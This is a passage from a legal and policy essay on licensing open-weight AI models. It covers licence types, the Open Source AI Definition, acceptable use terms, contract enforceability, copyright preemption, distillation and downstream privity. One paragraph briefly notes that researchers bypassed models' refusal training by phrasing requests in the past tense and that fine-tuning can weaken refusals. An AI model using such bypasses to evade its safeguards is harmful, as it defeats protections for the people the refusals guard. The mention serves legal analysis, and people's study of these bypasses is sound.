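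If A had used the K3 licence, D could sell access to the model freely until its group's revenue passed $20 million, and would then have to reach an agreement with A. E would only have to obey the law. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and doesn't claim that it is open source. He also found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most at Moonshot's own price. The revenue clause evidently did not stop other companies from hosting the model, though it may have helped Moonshot get paid when they did.

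Some licences restrict competitors of any size. xAI's licence for Grok 2 forbids using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models, except for permitted fine-tuning of Grok 2 itself.

Meta helped draft OpenMDW with Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, but did not use it for its main open-weight release of autumn 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a new Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, according to the hosting company Baseten. Google has loosened its terms and Moonshot has tightened its own, while Meta uses a different licence for each family of models.

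### How common each type is

Permissive licences are the most common type among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found permissive licences on 307 (61.4 per cent). Apache 2.0 accounted for 223 and MIT for 63. Another 106 models (21.2 per cent) came with an acceptable use policy, usually as part of a custom licence such as Llama's or a RAIL. Seventy-five had no explicit licence.

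Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2 per cent of the sample. The researchers did not count the company's usage policy because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would raise the share of models with a use policy from 21.2 to 40.4 per cent, so the result depends heavily on whether a policy that few downloaders see should count.

Popular models are not typical of the site as a whole. In May 2026 RedMonk scanned all of the site's roughly 2.9 million models and found that almost 70 per cent had no licence. Of the rest, more than two thirds had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, or about a fifth of all models. Apache 2.0 was about two and a half times as common as MIT, and the RAIL family came third. In 2025 the Open Source Initiative found 20,069 models with the word "open" in their name or metadata, of which 58 per cent had an unknown licence and about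 28 per cent had Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Uploading a file without a licence gives nobody permission to copy it, if copyright protects the file at all. Most people on Hugging Face upload without a licence file, as C did.

### The Open Source AI Definition

An Apache licence on the weights is not enough to make a model open source under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition. The Initiative published version 1.0 in October 2024. As quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, the definition extends the freedoms of open-source software to whole AI systems, which people must be able to use "without having to ask for permission".

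To make these freedoms practical, the developer has to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. It doesn't have to release the training data, but it must give enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That includes describing all the data, including any it can't share, and listing where others can find or buy the rest.

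BLOOM does not pass the Initiative's review because its RAIL restricts use. BigScience documented the model's data, and the Initiative thought that BLOOM would probably pass with a different licence. Microsoft's Phi-2 has an MIT licence but does not pass because Microsoft did not release the training data or enough information about it. The Initiative's reviewers passed OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI.

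The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GNU licences, says a description of the training data is not enough. It considers a machine learning system free only if the data is free too, because the data serves many of the same purposes as a program's source code. The Initiative replies that publishing some data, such as patients' medical records, is unlawful, and that a stricter rule would exclude whole fields from open-source AI. Meta also objects to the Initiative's definition, but says that no single definition can cover such varied systems. RedMonk would not apply the term "open source" to AI at all.

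The Foundation has the better argument about what people need in order to study or rebuild a model. The dispute matters little for controlling use, though, because both organisations reject licences that forbid particular purposes. Where a law gives open-source models lighter duties, whether a model qualifies depends on the legislature's own test, and the European Union has written one.

### Applying the terms to real users

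Suppose a security researcher buys an infusion pump for her own laboratory and asks a model to write a working attack on it, so that she can report the flaw to the manufacturer. The Llama 4 policy forbids creating "malicious code" but doesn't specify whether that depends on what the code can do or on what its author intends. The distinction matters because her program could be identical to a criminal's. The Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek lists don't mention malware, so they allow her work as long as it is lawful. Meta's ban on removing safety measures is clearer, but it also applies to a researcher who removes a model's refusals only to measure how easily others could do it.

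BigScience's licence for BLOOM bans "medical advice and medical results interpretation" and makes no exception for doctors, so it could forbid a hospital from using the model to summarise blood tests for the doctor on duty. A court might decide that BigScience only meant to stop chatbots from diagnosing the public, but the hospital can't count on that. The Llama policy instead bans the unlicensed practice of medicine. This rule is much easier to apply, because a medical regulator has already decided who has a licence.

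DeepSeek's ban on military use "in any way" seems to prevent a contractor from using the models it covers to translate a truck maintenance manual for an army, though the contractor could switch to R1, which has no such ban. The Stable Diffusion list has no ban on military use either, so under those terms an army could do things that a police force could not. The Llama policy forbids military uses, yet in November 2024 Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool on an older Llama model, and Meta had called any such use unauthorised. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* now has an entry for government agencies and their partners who are unsure whether their use is permitted. In practice the contractor has to find out Meta's position on the army in question,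 because the policy does not include it.

None of the standard lists clearly forbids E's secret files. The Llama policy prohibits collecting private information about people unless the user has a legal right to do so. European data protection law would probably make E's work unlawful, which would breach the policy. In much of the United States, a licensed investigator may legally compile such files, so the policy would allow it. DeepSeek's licence forbids generating or spreading personal information "without due authorization or for unreasonable use", and a court would have to decide what is unreasonable.

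A's own ban on secret monitoring covers E, as well as a journalist who uses the model to go through a minister's expense claims before asking for comment. A could add an exception for journalism, but would then have to say who counts as a journalist.

### Terms that nobody enforces

These examples support the objection that people can't predict how "responsible" terms will apply. Kevin Klyman, who studied acceptable use policies in 2024, thinks restrictions on conduct are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on exploiting children easily meets these conditions, but one on interpreting medical results doesn't.

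*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that a use policy can create shared expectations even where a lawsuit is impractical. Websites could make users acknowledge the policy before downloading, users could report obvious violations, and hosts could give well-documented models more prominence or remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. The paper also recommends standard wording and proposes a revised Apache licence with a use policy attached.

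This reply is reasonable for conduct that nearly everyone condemns, since a host can remove a model for generating child abuse images without parsing the licence closely. It is weaker for disputed cases. A policy can't shape the behaviour of people who never see it, and only about a fifth of the most popular models came with any mention of one. People with lawyers are the most likely to read the terms. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, calls the licence "the threshold issue" and advises companies to check it for limits on commercial use, acceptable use and competing models before deploying a model. A vague ban may therefore deter the hospital but not E, who has never seen the licence.

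Google's change of licence suggests that this drawback is real, although Google also had a commercial interest in winning developers back from permissively licensed rivals such as Qwen. The benefit is harder to establish, and the researchers who defend use policies list whether such policies reduce misuse at all as a question for future work. Standard wording would let the hospital's lawyers read one list instead of a different one for every model, but they would still have to guess what "medical results interpretation" means.

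## Whether licences and terms of service bind as contracts

Even a well-worded ban on secret monitoring helps A only if it binds somebody. If nobody owns the weights, A has to rely on a contract, and the first person it can hope to bind is B, who downloaded the model from A's own page. A must show that B agreed to the ban and that federal copyright law doesn't override the contract, since it can do so even for material that copyright doesn't protect. A also needs a remedy worth the cost of suing.

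### How a downloader comes to agree

A contract needs an exchange. Even if A owns nothing, it can offer B access to the file, because it controls the download page and doesn't have to let B in. B gives its promise in return for the download.

Signed terms are the easiest to prove. A hospital whose lawyers negotiate with a developer for early access can hardly deny that it agreed. Most people who download a model sign nothing, so courts look at how the website presented its terms. Henderson and Lemley describe how the Ninth Circuit sorts these cases. It enforces "clickwrap" terms, which users accept by ticking a box or pressing a button. It does not enforce "browsewrap" terms, which sit behind a link and are meant to bind everyone who uses the site. A "sign-in wrap" falls between the two and uses a notice near a button to tell users that they accept the terms by continuing. In *Chabolla v.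 ClassPass* (2025), the court refused to hold a fitness service's customer to sign-in wrap terms because the notices on the sign-up screens were not clear enough.

Meta and Stability AI make people click to accept the licence terms before downloading models from their official pages. Many other models have no such step, so a programmer can download one without seeing any terms.

Open-source programmers have rarely needed recipients to click "accept", because they can rely on copyright. Under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), recipients don't have to accept the licence, but nothing else permits them to change or distribute the program. Anyone who distributes it has therefore either accepted the licence or infringed the copyright. That reasoning fails for a file that isn't protected by copyright. Nobody needs permission to copy such a file, so copying it is poor evidence of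 accepting a licence. A licence included as a text file works for Linux, but model weights without copyright protection may need an "accept" button.

A gated release makes users click to accept the terms and records which account accepted which version, and on what date. It also gives A the name of someone to sue, though many gates accept a throwaway email address. The terms bind only people who go through the gate. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that a data company had broken Meta's terms by collecting public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because the company could reach the posts without logging in. If A's file is also available on an open page, A can expect the same result against anyone who downloads it there.

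### When copyright law overrides a contract

State law governs contracts, but section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute a work. Lawyers call this express preemption. A contract claim avoids it only if the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim.

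The Copyright Act's preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. The Sixth Circuit has described the shadow cast by the Act's preemption as "notably broader than the wing of its protection". Congress deliberately left facts and unoriginal works free for everyone, and a company would undo that choice if it could restrict their use through terms on a web page. A contract therefore may not fill the gap that copyright leaves.

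*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the best case for the view that the Copyright Act almost never preempts a contract. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold cheaply to consumers and at a higher price to businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version, whose licence banned commercial use, and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway. It reasoned that copyright binds everyone, whereas "a simple two-party contract" binds only those who agree to it, so the rights they create are not equivalent. On this view, agreement is the extra element that distinguishes a contract claim from a copyright claim.

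In an earlier case, *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit instead refused to enforce a licence's ban on reverse engineering, which means taking a program apart to see how it works. Vault sold disks that prevented people from copying the software on them. Quaid took Vault's program apart and sold a program that defeated the protection. A Louisiana statute expressly allowed such bans, but the court held that federal copyright law preempted that part of the statute. Courts have since disagreed about similar terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a ban on reverse engineering over a dissent.

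The facts of *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) are closer to an AI developer's position. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of obtaining its transcriptions through another company and displaying them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of service, which banned copying them for commercial purposes. The Second Circuit held that the Act preempted the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying, which copyright law governs. The ruling is a summary order, which does not bind later panels, but the court had reasoned in much the same way in a published 2019 decision, *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering*.

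In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup reached a similar result on different grounds. Bright Data had copied public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup relied on conflict preemption, which displaces state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. He found that X was trying to exclude others without an owner's right to do so, and that its terms would prevent fair use and restrict material that Congress meant to leave free. He wrote that X was building "its own private copyright system". He contrasted X's mass terms with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, so the hospital that negotiated before signing would find it harder to use his reasoning against A.

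The decision came from a trial court, so it binds no other judge. But Henderson and Lemley point out that *ProCD* never considered conflict preemption, so even courts that follow *ProCD* could find conflict preemption. They count the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, among the courts most willing to hold contracts preempted. Meta's Llama licences send disputes to California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

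A's weak claim to ownership might also help it. Section 301 covers only the types of work that copyright deals with. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas fall outside those types, so the Act did not preempt a claim over a stolen idea. If weights are a process rather than a work of authorship, A could argue that the Act does not preempt its contract either. Henderson and Lemley think *Dunlap* is wrong and hope that other courts will ignore it. They expect preemption to cover material without a human author, as it covers facts, but acknowledge that no court had directly decided the point for machine-produced works.

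European law is more favourable to a party that restricts use by contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the operator of a price-comparison site had ticked a box accepting Ryanair's terms, which banned commercial scraping of its flight data. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protected the data, the Database Directive's guarantees for users would not apply either. The Directive would then not stop Ryanair from restricting use by contract, though national law could.

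### Bans on competing, on commerce and on harm

Of the terms developers put in their contracts, bans on building competing models are the most vulnerable to preemption. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped the ban in Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derivative models to start with "Llama". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had comparable bans for their hosted models. Henderson and Lemley find these terms almost identical to the one in *Genius*, because the developer is trying to control the reuse of outputs it probably doesn't own.

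Competition law can also make it harder to enforce a term that bans customers from competing. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it deals only on condition that the other side won't compete. Suing for copyright infringement instead of breach of contract would not avoid the problem, even if the developer owned the copyright in the weights. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce a copyright because the owner's licence banned customers from developing rival software for 99 years. California also has a statute against agreements not to compete, though in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) its Supreme Court held that such agreements between businesses are void only if they harm competition on balance.

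Judges may also notice that AI developers defend their own training on other people's work as fair use. A developer that forbids others to learn from its model is therefore asking for protection it denies to novelists. Henderson and Lemley allow that a court might hesitate to excuse someone who copied a whole model, but they think training a new model on the outputs or weights of an old one resembles what developers do when they train on other people's work.

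Limits on commercial use are more likely to be enforced. *ProCD* upheld one, and most courts enforce a promise to pay for something even where they would preempt a promise not to copy it. But a non-commercial licence is not quite a promise to pay, because it lets the developer refuse a competitor whatever the competitor offers. The Second Circuit would probably preempt such a licence if the "use" it restricted were copying, and Alsup counted X's wish to charge for its data against X. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, which require larger hosting companies to reach an agreement before they sell access, are open to the same objection, so a fixed fee would be safer.

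Responsible-use terms are the least like copyright. A ban on impersonating people protects their privacy and reputation, and a ban on writing malware protects computer users. Neither ban depends on copying, so a court could find the extra element it needs. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that uses ChatGPT to write replies to strangers on social media for a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could say that it objects to the deception and the resulting damage to itself, and that the copying of text is incidental. But a term with a responsible purpose can still fail. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once threatened to collect money from users who knowingly infringed other people's intellectual property at its expense. That made the contract claim depend on infringement, which is the subject of copyright law.

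A's ban on secret monitoring fits this pattern well. The ban is far removed from copying, so it would be hard to enforce through copyright, but this helps A in contract, because a contract claim is safest when it has nothing to do with copying. Alsup also said that copyright should not preempt state privacy laws. But he was talking about laws that a legislature had passed, and a judge might not treat a company's rules the same way just because they mention privacy.

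### What a court could award

Suppose A proves that B agreed, defeats the preemption argument and shows that B used the model to spy on tenants. Contract damages aim to put A in the position it would have been in if B had kept the promise. A gave the model away, so it lost no money from the breach, and a court might award it only a nominal dollar. Moonshot could prove its loss more easily by pointing to the fees that other hosting companies pay.

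A can try to fix the sum in advance. Courts enforce a liquidated damages clause if the amount was a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. X adopted this method in its terms of November 2024, which charge $15,000 for each million posts that someone accesses beyond the permitted volume in a day. For 50 million such posts the bill is

50 × $15,000 = $750,000.

X sells access to its data, so it can refer to a market price. A would struggle to explain why a software company loses $15,000 when someone spies on one tenant.

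An injunction would suit A better. Courts order people to keep a promise when money is an inadequate substitute, so the difficulty of calculating A's loss helps it here. A still has to show that the breach does it real harm, which is hard for a company that has no dealings with the tenants. The court also needs a defendant it can find and punish for disobeying the order.

### Who may sue

A lawsuit over televisions may help to settle whether people like the tenants, who suffered the real harm, can sue. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, bought a Vizio smart television in 2018 and found that it ran Linux and other software under the GPL, which requires companies that distribute the software to provide its source code. The Conservancy asked for the code, thought Vizio's answers inadequate, and sued in California in 2021. The Conservancy, which did not write the software,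 claims the right to sue as a third-party beneficiary rather than as a copyright owner. A third-party beneficiary is someone who can enforce a contract between others because it was meant to benefit them.

Vizio argued that the Copyright Act preempted this claim. A federal court disagreed and returned the case to state court. The Software Freedom Conservancy explains that the state court did not have to follow that ruling. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the state court also rejected the preemption argument in December 2023. The result makes sense under the extra-element test, because a copyright owner has no exclusive right to receive somebody else's source code. By the same logic, a contractual promise to publish the data used for fine-tuning might survive preemption where a ban on copying would not.

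The rest of the case has moved slowly. FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reports that Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling for the Conservancy on 4 December 2025, but the court then cancelled the January trial. In February 2026 she decided that a jury had to resolve the main disputes. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that she found the law on third-party beneficiaries unsettled here, partly because the parties disagree about what the licence was intended to do. The Conservancy also alleges that a menu in the television offered the source code on request, and says that an employee accepted this offer through customer support. The parties dispute who asked and when. Baker Botts gave the trial date as August 2026, while the Conservancy lists it as late 2026.

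Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to have trouble proving a financial loss, since it wants to promote open source, not recover money. The court could instead order specific performance, which here means making Vizio hand over the code. The tenants could prove a loss more easily in a claim against A, because a court can put a value on their injury. In California they would have to show, among other things, that protecting them was a motivating purpose of the contract between A and B. A ban on secret monitoring has hardly any other purpose, and A could remove the doubt by stating in the licence that people whom a user monitors may enforce it.

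### Two federal statutes as substitutes

A might prefer a claim that does not depend on agreement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In *Reimerdes*, where the studios owned the films on the DVDs, the Act stopped the distribution of the DVD program. But if nobody owns the weights, a measure that controls access to them does not protect a copyrighted work of A's, and once A has published the file, no such measure is in place anyway.

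A developer could argue that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is a lock, and that anyone who removes the refusals by fine-tuning has broken it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such brittle training counts. Researchers have got past it by putting a request in the past tense, and customers have weakened it by accident while fine-tuning a model for ordinary work. In 2024 the US Copyright Office likewise concluded that bypassing a model's guardrails in these ways was not circumvention, so researchers who had asked for an exemption to protect their safety tests didn't need one.

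The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, once looked more promising. It punishes people who "exceed authorized access" to a computer, and some courts used to apply that to anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. B is in a stronger position than Van Buren, because A gave B the entire file and B worked with it on B's own computer. The Act would still help A against someone who broke into its servers and took an unreleased model.

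### Hosted models and bans on distillation

A company that keeps its weights private and sells access can enforce its terms without going to court. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president, because the bot broke OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI has also threatened to ban users who try to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. Nobody has to decide whether the terms are a valid contract, because OpenAI is only refusing to keep providing a service.

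Distillation tests how far terms of service can restrict users, because it requires only a hosted model's answers to many varied prompts. Stanford researchers used it in 2023 to make Alpaca, fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, citing both Meta's licence and OpenAI's ban on developing competing models. Both sets of terms therefore influenced their decision, whether or not a court would have enforced them.

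Less cooperative users are harder to stop. The company has to monitor its customers to catch them, even though some customers send it confidential material, and a customer who loses one account can open another. Evasion can strengthen the company's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a firm broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. But closing an account does not retrieve the answers the customer has already saved. In January 2025 OpenAI and others accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, and Melissa Holyoak, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, called that unfair competition. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights by then, and suspending accounts could not recall them.

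Someone can distil an open-weight model on their own machine without an account, so the developer doesn't see the prompts and can't cut off access.

### The record of enforcement

Henderson and Lemley noted the absence of lawsuits in early 2025, even though there were possible defendants. Many people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence forbids. Meta stopped pursuing its takedown notices for the first Llama model as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

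Cost does not fully explain the companies' reluctance to sue over their terms, since some of these companies are among the richest in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that they are afraid of winning. AI developers collect training data from websites whose own terms increasingly forbid it, so a ruling that such terms are enforceable could harm them more than any misuse of their models. Losing would also harm them, because it would extend preemption and show others that they could ignore the developers' terms.

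In the best-known alleged breach, researchers linked to the Chinese army built a tool on Llama despite Meta's ban on military use. Reuters reported that the researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta told Reuters that such use was unauthorised and that one outdated model mattered little beside China's own spending on AI.

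Özcan and colleagues cite the episode to show that licence terms are hard to enforce. The terms did not deter this user, but the episode is weaker evidence about contract law, because an American court has no practical way to punish a foreign army's research institute, even for breaching an undoubtedly valid contract. A company in Texas that broke the same term would face much greater legal risk.

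### Statutes or private terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, and that courts should not enforce whatever terms a company posts on its website. A statute applies to people who never agreed to anything, and voters can change it. A company answers to its shareholders and is likely to be much quicker to enforce a ban on competing models than a ban on harassment. Public authorities can also act against harmful uses without relying on the licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued under California's law against unfair business practices, targeting the owners of websites that used modified open models to make fake nude images.

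Private terms do some harm even if nobody enforces them. A university may tell its researchers to obey Meta's ban on removing safety measures, which criminals will ignore. Henderson and Lemley also worry that the terms give policymakers a false sense of security.

The main argument for private enforcement is that contracts can restrict uses the government may not ban. The First Amendment protects much hate speech and some disinformation, so a contract may be the only legal way to prevent a model from being used to produce such speech. A developer can also revise its terms in a week. Henderson and Lemley accept part of this argument, and want courts to enforce some narrow responsible-use terms while rejecting bans on competition. That distinction is sensible, and it would allow courts to enforce a specific ban on covert surveillance. But this approach depends on a developer being willing to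 sue over harm to strangers, and the record up to early 2025 contains no example of one. The argument is much stronger for hosted models, where the developer only has to close an account.

California has combined contract with statute. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers of large generative systems to put a hidden mark in what their models produce, and to require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add it. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much, since revoking a licence to something nobody owns may have no effect. But the Act also requires the licensee to stop using the system after the revocation, and that statutory duty applies whether or not the contract is enforceable. A company that downloaded the model from a third party's page could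 still argue that it was never a licensee and so has no such duty.

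## Whether licence terms reach later users of a copied or modified model

B is the easiest person for A to bind, because B clicked "accept" on A's page. But A wants to stop E, who is three steps further along the chain and has never dealt with A. That distance matters because of privity, the rule that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

### Who has agreed to what

Suppose A's licence requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the licence, and B does so. B's upload page has no "accept" button, so C downloads the model without agreeing to anything. The licence file is in the same folder, but an American court might well treat an unread file like terms behind a link. C then uploads the compressed version without the file, so D has no licence to read. D has agreed to its cloud company's terms, and E has agreed to D's. D could have banned covert surveillance in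 its own terms of service, but it had no reason to copy the licence's ban because it didn't know about it.

A therefore has a contract only with B, who has kept every promise in it. If B had left out the licence, A could sue B but would struggle to prove any loss. Henderson and Lemley think the problem is worse for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because open-weight licences are meant to let people share the model.

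Copyright would apply to C and D, who both copied the file, but probably not to E, who sends requests to D's server and receives text without copying the weights.

### Ways of carrying terms onward

Open-source programmers avoid the privity problem with copyleft. Under version 3 of the GPL, everyone who receives a program automatically gets a licence from its original authors on the same conditions, whoever handed over the copy. As in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, this depends entirely on copyright, so it fails if nobody owns copyright in the weights.

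The Llama, Gemma 1 to 3 and RAIL licences require each distributor to impose the terms on the next recipient. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, requires distributors to include its list of forbidden uses as an enforceable provision in their own agreements. A clause like this can work through contract alone, but only until someone passes the model on without obtaining a real agreement from the recipient.

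Even people who want to comply have to check which licence applies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a technical study that used models from four families, lists their licences. Three of its Qwen2.5 models are under Apache 2.0, while a smaller one has a non-commercial research licence. The code for Gemma 2 is under Apache 2.0, but the weights are not. The researchers released only code and aggregate results, and warned anyone distributing a derived model to check the terms of its base model.

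Naming rules, such as Meta's requirement that the names of derivative models start with "Llama", would at least help a developer find the copies. Trademark law can stop people from using a name misleadingly, but it can't make them use the name, so enforcing a naming rule also requires copyright or a contract. Henderson and Lemley count naming rules among the terms that relate directly to copying and making derivatives, which courts are most likely to find preempted.

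A developer might instead claim that a restriction attaches to the object and binds whoever holds it. American courts have long been wary of such claims. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher printed a notice in a novel forbidding shops to sell it for less than a dollar, and Macy's sold it for 89 cents. The Supreme Court held that copyright gave the publisher no control over the resale price, and the publisher had no contract with Macy's. Henderson and Lemley write that courts have sometimes accepted restrictions that "run with" software, generally where the terms travel with a particular copy and appear for each new user. A weight file displays nothing when someone loads it, and C's compressed version is a new file. If nobody owns the weights, the restriction also has no property to attach to.

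### Copyleft applied to weights

Some developers have put models under copyleft licences anyway. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, presented at a conference in 2026) examines what those licences would require if they covered weights. Duan and colleagues built a program that takes a description of how someone made a model and works out which licence terms apply. The GPL was written for source code and compiled code, so they had to match its terms to what people do with models. They chose broad readings to catch as many potential problems as possible, which makes their results a favourable test for copyleft.

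Fine-tuning is the form of reuse that most clearly counts as modification. Duan and colleagues treat it that way because the new model contains a large part of the old one. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) also regards a fine-tuned model as a derivative work of both the original model and the fine-tuning data. Someone who fine-tuned a GPL model and published the result would have to license it under the GPL and provide the source.

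It is less clear what counts as a model's source. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. Most people modify a model by fine-tuning its weights, so the weights might count as their own source, and B could comply simply by uploading them. A 2025 proposal on Debian's website rejects this reading because changing a model at a deeper level requires the training data and the training program. On that view, B could not comply, and so could not share the model, because A never released its training data.

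B could also publish only an adapter, which contains none of A's weights, and let users combine it with A's model on their own machines. Programmers have argued for decades about a similar case, where a program loads someone else's library only when it runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that nobody has cleanly settled where copyleft stops in such cases, because the two works are combined only in the memory of the user's computer and no one distributes the combined version.

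Merging two models can produce weights that appear in neither. If one model has the value 0.2 in some position and the other has 0.6, averaging them gives 0.4. Duan and colleagues still treat the merged model as containing inseparable portions of both, and therefore as covered by both licences. Those licences may conflict. The GPL forbids distributors to add restrictions and a RAIL requires them to pass restrictions on, so nobody could distribute a merger of a GPL model and a RAIL model while complying with both licences.

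A distilled model imitates the original but contains no part of it, so copyright in the original's weights would probably not reach it. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, contributors see an arguable case for a contractual duty to share distilled models, but think its enforceability uncertain. Duan and colleagues give the example of SmolLM-360M-Instruct, a small model fine-tuned partly on conversations generated by Llama 3.1. One could argue that this is distillation and Meta's terms apply, or that they don't because nobody used Llama itself in the training. SmolLM's model card doesn't mention Meta's restrictions.

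DeepSeek's distilled models are easier to classify because they are existing Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that they carry the original models' terms as well as DeepSeek's MIT licence. Meta's terms apply to the Llama versions because those contain altered Llama weights, whether or not distillation alone would extend a model's licence to the new model.

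Copyleft is weakest against a business like D's. The GPL's duty to share applies when someone distributes a copy, and D distributes nothing. The Free Software Foundation wrote another licence, the AGPL, to cover people who modify a program and offer it over a network. Duan and colleagues used their program to test how the AGPL applies to PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL, and CKIP-Transformers, a set of Chinese models under the GPL. For an online service that combined the two, the program reported that the AGPL covered the combination and that the operator should disclose its source. It reported no such duty for a service running an unmodified copy of PhoBERT, or for an operator who sold the combined model's output instead of access to it.

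D runs C's file without modifying it, so even the AGPL would not require D to offer its customers source code. Copyleft would not stop E's surveillance either, because it keeps a work open and lets people use it for any purpose.

Several groups have drafted replacements. Duan and colleagues wrote a set of model licences, including one that requires people who offer a model online to disclose its source. The French consultancy inno3 has proposed a note that adapts existing copyleft licences to software containing AI models. These drafts would settle some arguments about definitions, but they would still bind later users only if the licensor owns rights in the model or the users have agreed to the terms. *The case for contextual copyleft* (2026) proposes a licence for the open-source code on which developers train, with conditions that extend to the resulting model. This licence has a firmer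 legal basis because programmers own their code. If training on the code is fair use, however, an American developer can ignore the licence.

### What happens to the terms in practice

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Queen's University in Canada, measured how often licence terms survive from one step to the next. The researchers collected data on 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets from Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for Python code that used any of 9,112 popular models, checking that the code loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They found about 136,000 software projects. They identified each project's licence with a scanning tool and compared it with the model's, using a table of which licences are compatible.

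Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5 per cent) had conflicting licences. In 85 per cent of these conflicts, the model had a licence designed for AI, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive one. The total depends heavily on the table used to judge whether licences are compatible. Under a European Union table, only 3.2 per cent of links conflicted, and under one from an earlier study, 1.1 per cent did. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to their own table's coverage of AI licences, which commonly require applications to include the original terms.

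The audit is better evidence that people who look only at a project won't learn about the model's restrictions than that a third of these links broke a licence. A project's MIT licence normally covers the project's own code. The search looked for models' Hugging Face names, and a project can contain a model's name and a line that downloads it without containing any weights. Its developers then distribute no copy of the model, and their users download it from its original page.

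In a later audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), the same group, Jewitt, Li and colleagues, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where all three had a known licence, AI-specific licences survived 55.8 per cent of the steps from dataset to model, but only 4.2 per cent of those from model to application. For example, StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that restricts its use, and 314 of the 321 applications built on it with a known licence had dropped StarCoder's licence. By contrast, copyleft licences survived more often at the second step (39 per cent) than at the first (0.9 per cent). Jewitt and colleagues suggest that application developers have long experience with copyleft and tools that support it, whereas AI licences are new to them.

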